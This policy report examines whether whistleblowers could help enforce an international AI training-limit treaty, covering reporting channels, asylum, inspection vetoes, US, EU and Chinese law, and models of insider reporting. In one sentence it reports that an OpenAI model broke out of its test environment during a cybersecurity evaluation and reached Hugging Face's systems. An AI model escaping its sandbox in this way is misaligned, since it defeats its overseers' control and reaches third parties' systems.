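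Article X also has no provision for whistleblowers who took part in the violation. Article IX requires each country to impose penalties heavy enough to deter prohibited research, so a researcher who reports her own project may be confessing to a crime. Article IX gives researchers a secure way to report banned techniques they discover by accident, but this doesn't help someone who spent a year working on one. An AI agreement could easily copy the model convention's leniency for participants who confess early.

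As in Szilard's story, mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement, and so would revealing her identity without authorisation. An Executive Council would decide whether a violation had happened. It could then require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. At first the Council would have only two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus, so either country could block a finding that it had jailed one of its own engineers for reporting. Whistleblowers would be safer in other countries, because a country without a seat could not block such a finding.

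The draft agreement also may not keep whistleblowers anonymous. A permanent organisation called the Coalition Technical Body would run confidential channels that accept anonymous reports, and each country would run a compatible channel at home. Staff could reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. Yet the same article requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered. An engineer at a secret site in either country who wrote to the technical body would have to assume that their own government would read the report. Staff could remove the engineer's name, but the details might still identify the source if only a dozen people had seen the building. The draft doesn't settle whether the confidentiality rule or the sharing rule takes priority.

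The engineer could instead go straight to the rival government, since Article X protects reports to any member state. That might keep the tip from the accused government, but it would look much like spying. In 1971, Portnoy suggested that informants report to an international authority, which would forward each report to a rival power. The rival would check the claim against its satellite photographs and spies' reports before anyone confronted the accused government. The MIRI draft could get some of the same benefit if the technical body never sent a country reports about that country.

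### Would whistleblowers get paid?

Article X establishes "protections, incentives, and assistance" for whistleblowers, but none of its clauses mentions money. Scher and colleagues discuss payment only in their commentary. In the notes to Article IX, they suggest that governments could interview AI researchers and offer financial incentives and asylum to those who report violations. In the notes to Article X, they treat payment as optional and warn that it "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The draft therefore leaves governments free to pay rewards but doesn't require them to.

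The objection is mainly political. A government is less likely to sign an agreement if it thinks its rivals will use it to bribe its citizens. That worry is strongest when the money comes from the rival, and it should be weaker if both governments pay into a common fund.

Scher was more willing to offer money in 2026. He recommends strong incentives if possible, such as the share of penalties that the US securities regulator pays to whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues also suggest rewards, but only for allegations that someone can confirm independently, to discourage people from inventing violations. That requirement is sensible, but confirming a tip about a secret site will often require an inspection, and if the accused government can block the inspection, it may be able to block the reward too.

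The MIRI draft relies mostly on other motives. Scher and colleagues think that some people in secret projects will be afraid of superintelligence, so they concentrate on making reporting safer and less of a sacrifice. They also want national leaders to call reporting a patriotic or humanitarian duty, much as the Russian government does in Szilard's story. As a real precedent, Scher cites CIA director James Schlesinger's 1973 order that all employees report any activities outside the agency's charter. However, Schlesinger was asking people to report to their own director, and encouraging reports to a foreign verifier is a much bigger step for a government.

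### How to report when someone is watching

An anonymous web form might not be enough for someone in a closely guarded project. Baker and colleagues point out that encryption and tools such as Tor, which hides who is communicating with whom, can protect a message as it travels across the internet. They can't protect an employee who works under a camera or whose employer has tampered with her computer. The researchers therefore propose meetings in person, arranged so that a visit doesn't reveal who has something to report:

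1. The verifier sets up a physically secure building, perhaps an office close to the workplace.
2. The agreement requires the inspected party to send relevant employees there at regular intervals.
3. Each visit lasts the same length of time, whether or not the employee reports anything.
4. During the visit, employees can look at what their employer has declared about their work and point out anything that is wrong.
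5. The verifier and the inspected party agree in advance on what employees may disclose and what the verifier may ask.

Employees can be useful in step 4 even if they don't know about a violation. Suppose a company has declared that a project used 4,000 chips for three months, but an engineer on that project remembers using 1,000. She may not know what the other 3,000 were doing, but her report would show the verifier that the declaration is probably false. This gets around some compartmentalisation, because no single employee has to understand the whole scheme.

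Baker and colleagues describe a low-tech way to protect any valuable secrets in the employer's declarations. The employer loads the relevant files onto a personal computer. The employee reads them while a representative of each side supervises from where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The verifier takes away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the files and would change if anyone altered them. The verifier can compare this hash with one from the employer's other declarations to check that the employee saw the same version. Employees can't hand over models, data or code.

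The agreed list of questions also protects the inspected party, because employees can tell their employer if the verifier asks for trade secrets. But an employer with a legitimate reason to ask about the meeting can also ask what the employee said, which is a problem for whistleblowers. An agreement would need to limit those conversations, and it's hard to see how anyone would enforce the limit inside a military laboratory.

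The scheme would be expensive at large companies such as TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which each employ around 100,000 people, so Baker and colleagues would invite mainly the most relevant staff. The inspected party might then leave out people who know too much, or send impostors. The verifier could check the visitors against publication records and social media, test whether they understand their supposed jobs, and check whether the team is a normal size. The impostors could also report the deception.

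Some Cold War proposals had similar aims. The closest, which Portnoy mentions, was that an international authority should regularly question prominent scientists and engineers. This would have been safer for informants than Szilard's walk-in offices, because secret police watching the door would learn much less if everyone had to visit.

Melman's test letters would have let the authority check whether the post was working. Routine visits have a similar advantage, because the verifier will notice if an employee on the list doesn't come. But the post could reach many more people, including a cook or truck driver at a secret site who would be unlikely to get an appointment with the verifier.

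The biggest weakness of the visits as a way to find secret projects is that a government hiding an entire laboratory won't put its staff on the visiting list. The visits work best at organisations the verifier already knows about, where the violation might be an undeclared training run in a declared data centre. The verifier might still learn about a hidden laboratory from a chip supplier's employees, or notice that a well-known researcher has stopped coming. It would need other channels for people outside the list, and Baker and colleagues think Tor or something similar may be enough when the employer isn't watching closely.

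Equal visits also can't hide a source once the verifier acts on the tip. Suppose 400 employees visit in one month and one reports a hidden cluster in a warehouse. If only 15 of them knew about the warehouse, an inspection there the following week would cut the list of suspects from 400 to 15. The verifier could wait for a second source, but the training run might finish first. It could also inspect several innocent sites at once, but this would use up some of the limited inspections that the MIRI draft allows.

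Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state under inspection might evade their scheme by dividing the work so carefully, and choosing such loyal people, that everyone who knew about the violation would lie. The scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, not the smaller clusters that are hardest to find by other means.

### From a tip to an inspection

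Under the MIRI draft, a tip would go through these steps before and during a challenge inspection:

1. The technical body's Information Consolidation division receives the tip and can compare it with other information, such as official declarations and intelligence from member states.
2. A member state requests an inspection, or the division's analysis leads the Executive Council to consider one. The Council can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.
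3. The Council approves the inspection by consensus.
4. The accused country has to give access within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials from a member state may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site.
5. A team of inspectors enters. Both the accused country and the country that requested the inspection must have approved them.
6. The inspectors tell the Council only what is relevant to the agreement.

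The 24 hours give more warning than they seem to, at least for the two countries on the Council. The period starts only after the members agree, and by then the accused member will have taken part in the discussion. It may also have read the tip, since the technical body shares everything with Washington and Beijing. The draft has a separate procedure for disputes, which gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaining country can request an inspection without using that procedure, but if it uses the procedure first, the accused has most of a week to prepare.

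A hundred H100 chips fit in 13 standard eight-chip servers, which a single truck could take away before anyone was monitoring the site. A thousand chips would need 125 servers, which would be harder to move quickly, and the power supply and cooling equipment would still be there when the inspectors arrived.

Inspectors could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council agreed to change the limit. This protects countries from harassment but leaves little room for checking weak tips. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a secret data centre, because smelters use about as much power as data centres. If those visits counted towards the limit, a large country's smelters could easily use up the year's allowance.

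The most serious weakness is the consensus rule, which lets the American or Chinese government block an inspection when the tip concerns a project it runs. Those are the projects that would worry the other government most. The procedure should work better when the suspected project is in another country, as long as neither government wants to protect it.

Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by letting the United States and China verify compliance independently. Each would use its own satellites, spies and analysts, and each would receive all of the technical body's information. This would make it harder for either government to suppress a tip, and it would give an insider somewhere else to report. But it wouldn't guarantee access to a suspected site. If the United States received a credible tip about a military base in China and China refused an inspection, American analysts could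 look for supporting evidence but might not find any.

Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can presume that an uncooperative party is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make refusing an inspection itself a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a country that kept inspectors out after the Council had approved a visit would clearly break the agreement. But a Council member that voted against the visit would only be using a right the agreement gave it, and it might have an innocent reason, such as keeping inspectors away from a code-breaking centre on the same base.

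The accuser would still have other options. Under Article XII, a member state with credible evidence of a serious violation can take "protective actions" to stop it, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. The state should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but the actions can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A violator could therefore still face action after a veto, but the accuser would lose one of the easiest ways to find out whether the accusation is true, and may have to choose between ignoring the tip and risking a confrontation over it.

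Independent verification helps other countries even less. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to catch Chinese violations and China to catch American ones, since each has an interest in doing so. That is reasonable as long as the two remain rivals. If both were cheating and neither wanted to raise the issue, no other member could force an inspection of either.

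A stronger rule would be easy to write. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them, and the accused state has no vote. Scher now suggests giving countries no right of refusal, as the convention does. He also suggests international search warrants, which would be approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had already consented to. The country could then influence who made the decision, but it couldn't veto a search after a tip came in.

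Getting powerful countries to accept and obey such a rule would be difficult. No country has used the chemical convention's right to a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a great power would open a secret military site to one. Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China control of the Council because no agreement would work without them, and the two might refuse to join if they lost their vetoes. Independent verification makes the veto less damaging because a tip about either country could still alert its rival, but the tip might never lead to an inspection.

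### Asylum and the problem of getting out

Article X requires member states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents, and coordinate a safe route. This goes further than existing refugee law. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", and that countries may need to amend or supplement it so that AI whistleblowers qualify.

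The United States has eased its immigration rules before for people whose knowledge it wanted. Scher and colleagues cite two laws. The CIA Act of 1949 allows the country to admit up to a hundred people a year, including defectors' immediate families, if this serves national security or intelligence. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. Neither law required its beneficiaries to have reported a treaty violation.

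The number of places probably wouldn't be a problem, because one good witness may be enough to expose a project. Even if each whistleblower brought three relatives, a hundred places would cover 25 families a year. The bigger limitation is that both precedents brought foreigners to the United States. An American engineer who reported a secret American project would need another country to take her in, and she might not want to move to China. The MIRI draft would let her go to any member state, but a small country would have to withstand pressure from Washington to send her back.

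An employee who reports a secret project would also have to leave the country before anyone stopped her. A foreign government can issue travel documents, but the airport police work for the government that is hiding the project. Szilard's whistleblowers could bring their families. In Baker and colleagues' proposed scheme, however, the employee goes to the verifier's building on a working day, while her children are at school. She would leave them behind if she asked for protection there, and if she went home for them first, she would have to get the whole family across a border unnoticed.

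Whistleblowers would be safest if they took their families abroad before reporting the project. A salesman for a chip supplier could do this on holiday, but a researcher inside the project might not be able to, because a government serious about secrecy would probably have taken her passport.

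## What protection and payment can AI insiders get under today's law?

Draft treaties can promise to protect whistleblowers, but national courts would have to reinstate a dismissed engineer, and national legislatures would have to excuse her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. California and the European Union already protect some AI employees who report dangers, and members of Congress have proposed a federal law. None of these measures offers a reward. The closest proposal is a US bill that would pay people who report smuggled AI chips. In China, an insider who told a foreign verifier about a secret project would probably be committing a serious crime.

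### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, since most of those companies are based in the state. Employers there can't punish employees for reporting a violation of any law to the government or to someone inside the company. But if a company releases a model after safety tests show it can give a terrorist very effective help with a biological weapon, and no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who warns the government.

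In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign contracts that barred them from criticising it for life, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. LawAI points out that the law still lets companies ask for similar promises. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, but few employees will want to risk their savings on that possibility.

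In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people with safety concerns and to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts.

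Most states still do not protect private-sector employees who report a serious danger to the public if it breaks no law. New York and Illinois do, and federal law protects government employees who make such reports. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

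### What the new laws cover

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The EU extended its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which covers many areas of European law, to breaches of the AI Act. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive |
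|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks | Employees, and contractors in the 2026 version | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and "substantial and specific" dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
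| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who can act on it | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or the employer | An internal channel, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and the public in some cases |
| Remedy for retaliation | A lawsuit for a court order and legal fees | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit for the job back, double back pay and damages | Set by each member state, but the employer has to justify the dismissal |
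| Reward | None | None | None |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Awaiting a vote in August 2026 | AI Act breaches covered since August 2026 |

All three protect people who complain to their employer first. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers in its sample of well-known cases first reported inside their organisation. A law that protected only reports to the government would not have protected those people when they first reported.

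SB 53 covers few people. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A start-up that secretly trained a model with 10^25 FLOP would exceed the treaty's limit tenfold, but SB 53 wouldn't cover its staff. Even at the largest companies, an accountant who noticed payments for an unexplained data centre wouldn't qualify, because managing catastrophic risk isn't her job. The law also covers only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

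The employees it does cover get some useful help. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, an employee only has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

That rule matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have little way of knowing who is right.

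Grassley's bill would cover much more. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" has been used in federal law for decades, and courts have not read it to require employees to wait for a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to waive the protection or to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

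The EU protects only reports of illegal acts, but its laws cover more of the dangers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of these. An employee whose company ignores such a risk can therefore report a breach. An employer can't use a confidentiality agreement against someone whose report meets the conditions of the EU's whistleblower directive. People can also go to the press if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities have failed to act.

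Since November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has run an online tool for reporting their developers. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. The tool is probably the closest existing precedent for an AI treaty's reporting channel, because one office receives reports from 27 countries.

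The EU AI Act mostly concerns products. It exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A laboratory that trained a powerful model and never released it might not be breaking the Act, so a report about it might not qualify for protection.

### Would a treaty close the gap?

A ban on large training runs would help employees a great deal, because an engineer would no longer have to persuade anyone that a model was dangerous, only that she had good reason to think a run was over the limit. In California, the general law would then protect accountants as well as safety researchers. These benefits depend on legislatures turning the treaty into national law, since American courts often won't enforce a treaty until Congress has done so. The EU would also have to extend its directive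 to cover the new rules.

The whistleblower would also have to report to the right office. California's general law protects reports to American authorities and to people inside the company, but doesn't mention an international verifier. LawAI explains that a 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret when they report a suspected violation of law, but only if they report in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official. An engineer who sent details of a secret training run to the MIRI draft's technical body, rather than to the FBI, could lose that immunity. Congress could fix this fairly easily by adding the verifier to the law's list of permitted recipients.

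Some dangerous models would still be legal. A company might discover that a model it trained before the ban can design a pathogen, or that a model below the limit is much more capable than expected. The MIRI draft protects reports of legal activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, but a model that could help kill ten thousand people would not obviously meet that test. Countries would therefore need something like Grassley's standard alongside the treaty.

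The treaty would help least inside a government's own project. An American official can take classified information about wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, though the inspector general might not be much help if the White House had ordered the project. Giving defence secrets to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment, and neither California's labour law nor Grassley's bill would be a defence. Congress would have to write an exception for disclosures to the verifier into the espionage laws, which is a far bigger request than protecting employees at OpenAI.

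### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have found many ways around the rules. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that they have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Huawei also used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from TSMC. This was discovered only after an outside research firm, TechInsights, took a Huawei chip apart. By then, according to Lawfare, millions of the chips had reached China.

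The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people to report such violations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It would work like this:

1. Anyone, including a foreigner, can send BIS information it doesn't already have. They can use a secure website, or report anonymously with or without a lawyer.
2. BIS has 60 days to decide whether the report is credible. If it is, BIS must open a formal investigation.
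3. If the information leads to a fine, BIS may pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the amount it collects. To be eligible, the whistleblower must have submitted the information under penalty of perjury, and may have to give up anonymity.
4. The money comes from a new fund, which receives the fines from cases that depended on a whistleblower. BIS pays the start-up costs from its existing budget.
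5. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue to get the job back, with double back pay and legal costs.

The rewards could be very large in unusual cases. Fortune (2026) reports that BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026 for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China. If a whistleblower's information had led to that fine, the bill would have allowed a payment of roughly $25 million to $76 million. By comparison, IAPS calculates that all export penalties totaled $29 million in the median year since 2011. Even if whistleblowers' information had led to every one of those penalties, they would have shared less than $9 million.

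According to Lawfare, BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without proof that the company knew about the violation, so it particularly needs evidence from insiders. TechInsights could show where a chip came from, but an employee may have the email in which a manager approved the sale.

The bill calculates rewards only from fines, so a tip that let agents seize a shipment would earn nothing if nobody paid a fine. BIS also never has to pay, because the bill uses the word "may". Compliance staff and internal auditors, who are among the most likely to spot a suspicious order, usually can't collect, with exceptions such as when they told the company at least 120 days earlier. Sixty days is also a long time to decide whether a report is credible, since a cluster of a thousand smuggled H100s could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about 12 days.

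The larger problem is collecting the money. IAPS notes that many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, which may have no American assets and may be unable to pay a large fine. An employee there could expose a serious violation and receive nothing. She might also find it hard to sue a local employer in an American court for firing her.

One well-known case did begin with a tip. In February 2025, police in Singapore arrested three men over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Minister K Shanmugam said the investigation followed an anonymous tip that had not come from another country (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Prosecutors accused the men of lying to Dell and Super Micro about where the servers would go, in transactions worth $390 million (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore prosecutors say US server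 fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*, 2025).

IAPS treats the case as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. That is plausible, but the source could equally have been a competitor or a customer, and nobody has said publicly whether anyone paid for the information. The charge was fraud under Singapore's law, and the minister said the investigation was independent of American export controls. Still, the case shows that an anonymous report can be enough to start a large case when local police are willing to investigate.

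People who report chip smuggling can already get paid in some circumstances. The US Treasury runs a reward programme for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people with information about illegal exports to use it. But the programme pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. A fine from BIS alone doesn't count, so people who report smuggling would get nothing in many cases.

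The Senate passed the chip bill on 20 May 2026. As introduced in 2025, the bill allowed rewards only when penalties exceeded $1 million, but the version the Senate passed dropped that requirement. A House committee approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but the House had not voted by early June. In November, members of both parties called for tighter chip controls after a scandal involving Nvidia, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Those calls may help the bill, although they were mostly about restricting exports. Like Grassley's bill, the chip bill will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it by then.

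Beri and Baker suggest that a future AI whistleblower office could use the same 10% to 30% share to enforce domestic AI rules. They also think an international whistleblower programme could discourage countries from breaking an AI agreement. Chip smuggling is a decent test of the first idea, because the offenders are mostly companies and the American government wants to catch them. It is a much weaker test of the second, which would also have to work against governments' own projects.

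### What would happen to a whistleblower in China?

China encourages some people to report wrongdoing to its own authorities. Its constitution gives citizens the right to complain about officials and forbids retaliation against them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let users report services that break the law. Since 2021, market regulators have offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for reports of serious violations in areas such as food and drug safety, with higher payments for insiders. China doesn't appear to have a law like SB 53 that specifically protects AI employees who report dangers. But Beijing could extend these schemes fairly easily if it wanted to enforce a training limit on private companies.

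An insider in China who reports to a foreign body risks prosecution under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which makes it a crime to illegally supply state secrets or "intelligence" to organisations or individuals outside the country. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, but serious cases can bring life imprisonment, and another article permits the death penalty in the gravest ones. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lets officials classify information about science and technology, and they would almost certainly classify a covert government AI project.

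An engineer might not be safe even if the project were unclassified. In 2001, China's highest court interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished information that concerns national security or interests, which could easily cover details of a large training run. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data that relate to national security but are not state secrets. Since 2021, it has been a separate offence to illegally give a company's commercial secrets to foreign organisations, so an employee of a private AI developer would face a similar risk.

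The state also pays people to report whistleblowers. Under rules from 2022, the Ministry of State Security rewards information about threats to national security, paying more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for the most valuable reports. A colleague who noticed an engineer contacting the verifier could collect a reward for reporting it. The engineer might not be able to leave the country first, because people with access to state secrets need official permission to travel abroad.

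An AI agreement would not automatically change any of this. The MIRI draft would forbid China to prosecute whistleblowers, but a Chinese court would probably apply the criminal law unless China had amended it. Before the agreement took effect, the other parties could ask China to pass an explicit exemption for reports to the verifier, and ask the United States to add one to its espionage laws. Each side could check that the other had passed the exemption, because statutes are public, but it would be much harder to check whether the police were respecting it.

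## Would someone inside a secret AI project know enough, and speak?

Legal protection only matters if somebody inside a secret project recognises a violation and decides to report it. Large AI projects have employed hundreds of people, so somebody will probably know enough to recognise a violation. It is much harder to predict whether any of them will report it. AI systems are also taking over more of the work, which leaves fewer people who could.

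### Who would know about each kind of violation

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about three kinds of violation:

| Violation | Who would have information about it |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known project | Researchers and engineers on the project, officials and executives who order or coordinate the deception, and specialists who defeat the technical checks |
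| Undeclared work in a known data centre | The same groups, researchers on a legal project that managers have altered as cover, and staff who manage the cluster |
| A hidden data centre | Researchers, officials and specialists as above, people who design and build the site, maintenance staff and guards, suppliers of chips and energy, and finance, procurement and legal staff |

Hidden data centres have the most potential witnesses, and many of them could report one without understanding AI, because an unregistered cluster is illegal whatever it computes. A false declaration about a legal data centre is harder for informants to expose, because an electrician would see nothing unusual and only the researchers and their managers could report that the training run was larger than declared.

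Some of the specialists are few enough for a verifier to contact directly. A state that wanted to defeat the security features of AI chips might need help from hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good research on attacking hardware and all know each other. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people at a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because several have to approve it and others test the result.

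Companies have published contributor lists for some older models. OpenAI named 287 people for GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. The companies counted differently, and the lists probably leave out most of the people who built the data centres or supplied the chips. They may also include people a secret project wouldn't need, such as those who prepared the model for public release. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. A secret project that hired 287 of them would take about one in 17, and their former colleagues might notice.

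Whistleblowers tend to be well placed to know what is happening. More than 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases were insiders, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level staff or executives. These were well-known cases, so they probably over-represent people with good documents, but they suggest that a verifier should expect more from engineers and managers than from guards.

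### The chance that at least one person reports

A simple model shows how much the number of insiders matters. Suppose that *n* people know about a violation, and that each has the same chance *p* of making a report within a year that reaches the verifier. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is:

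1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, each person's chance of reporting within a year, is 0.5%, or one in 200, then the chance of at least one report in that year is about 76% with 287 people and about 10% with 20.

The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the rate from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the number of years before exposure. He assumed the secret had at least a 50% chance of leaking in that time, and calculated the lowest yearly rate per person that would fit.

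- **PRISM**, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), lasted about 6 years before Edward Snowden revealed it. With 30,000 people, the rate is about 4 in a million.
- **The Tuskegee study**, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, lasted 25 years after the treatment became available. With 6,700 people, the rate is again about 4 in a million.
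- **The FBI forensics scandal**, over unsound laboratory evidence, lasted 6 years after the bureau learned of the problem. With 500 people, the rate is about 245 in a million.

Even the highest of these is only a twentieth of 0.5%. Putting them into the simple model gives much less encouraging results:

| People who know | Chance of a report in a year at 4 in a million | At 245 in a million | At 0.5% |
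|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 287 | 0.1% | 7% | 76% |
| 1,254 | 0.5% | 26% | 99.8% |

Grimes's rates are probably too low, because he deliberately used high headcounts. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom presumably knew nothing about it. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, or about 0.04%. The rate would reach 0.5% only if about 25 people had known a secret that took six years to leak.

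His choice of cases, by contrast, raises the estimated rate, because all three secrets came out. A sample that included secrets nobody exposed would give a lower rate. The FBI case also shows that an insider can speak up and be ignored. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the scandal, had already written hundreds of letters about it to his superiors, who disregarded them.

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but this holds only at the high end of his own estimates. At 245 leaks in a million, a secret among 1,000 people has an even chance of lasting about three years, while at 4 in a million it has an even chance of lasting about 170. Unlike the simple model, his formula also understates the chance of a leak in very large groups. It treats 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* as the expected number of leaks in a year, but that expression can never exceed one, so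 a secret shared by a million people would have a 37% chance of surviving its first year.

A more basic objection is that the number of people who know a secret is alone a weak guide to whether any of them will talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when its members lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. No office offered Grimes's whistleblowers money and asylum. A whistleblower programme is meant to raise *p* above its historical level, while a government that treats reporting as treason tries to lower it, so nobody can infer the resulting *p* from the history of the FBI.

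There is little direct evidence on whether people inside a secret AI project would know enough and speak. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. According to the survey, much of the rest could probably be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips that might be in hidden clusters. It suggests whistleblower programmes as a complement to other methods, but notes that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining every method.

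The chance of a report also depends on how long people know about the project. If each of 287 people has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 76% over one year and almost 99% over three. But it is only about 13% over the five weeks that a thousand-chip cluster might take to pass the MIRI draft's training limit. A verifier is therefore much more likely to get a report if people learn of the project while it is still buying chips and hiring staff.

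### When everyone stays silent for the same reason

The formula assumes that whether one person stays silent is independent of whether the others do. Grimes makes the same assumption, and kept it in his later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. It fits a secret project poorly, because one security office chooses all the staff, watches them and tells them the same story about why the work is necessary.

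Suppose there is a 50% chance that selection and secrecy silence everyone, and a 50% chance that people decide independently as before. The chance that at least one of 287 people reports the project then falls from 76% to 38%. Adding more insiders no longer raises that chance much, because even a project with a million of them would have only a 50% chance of being reported.

Waiting also helps less. If no one reports a project of this kind in its first year, there is about an 81% chance that its staff are the silent type, so the chance of a report in the second year is only about 15%.

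Whether insiders decide independently to speak affects how much a verifier should infer from hearing nothing. Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a project of this size. If insiders decide independently, a year without a tip should lower that estimate to about 6%. If there is an even chance that everyone has been silenced, it should fall only to about 13%.

Ordinary differences in how likely people are to report distort the model's estimate much less. If 14 of the 287 each have a 10% chance of reporting and the other 273 would never report, the chance of a report is 77%, almost the same as before. But those 14 are the people a careful security office most wants to keep out.

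An agreement might make the remaining staff more alike. Scher expects a ban on frontier research to cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. People who obey the law or worry about superintelligence would probably leave first. Those who stayed would be more likely to think the work was justified, as Ken Alibek did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

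Nationalism can keep people quiet for the same reason. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that nationalism can also motivate spies, as can money and the belief, common among AI scientists, that research should be open. A researcher with ties to another country might feel motivated both to stay quiet and to spy.

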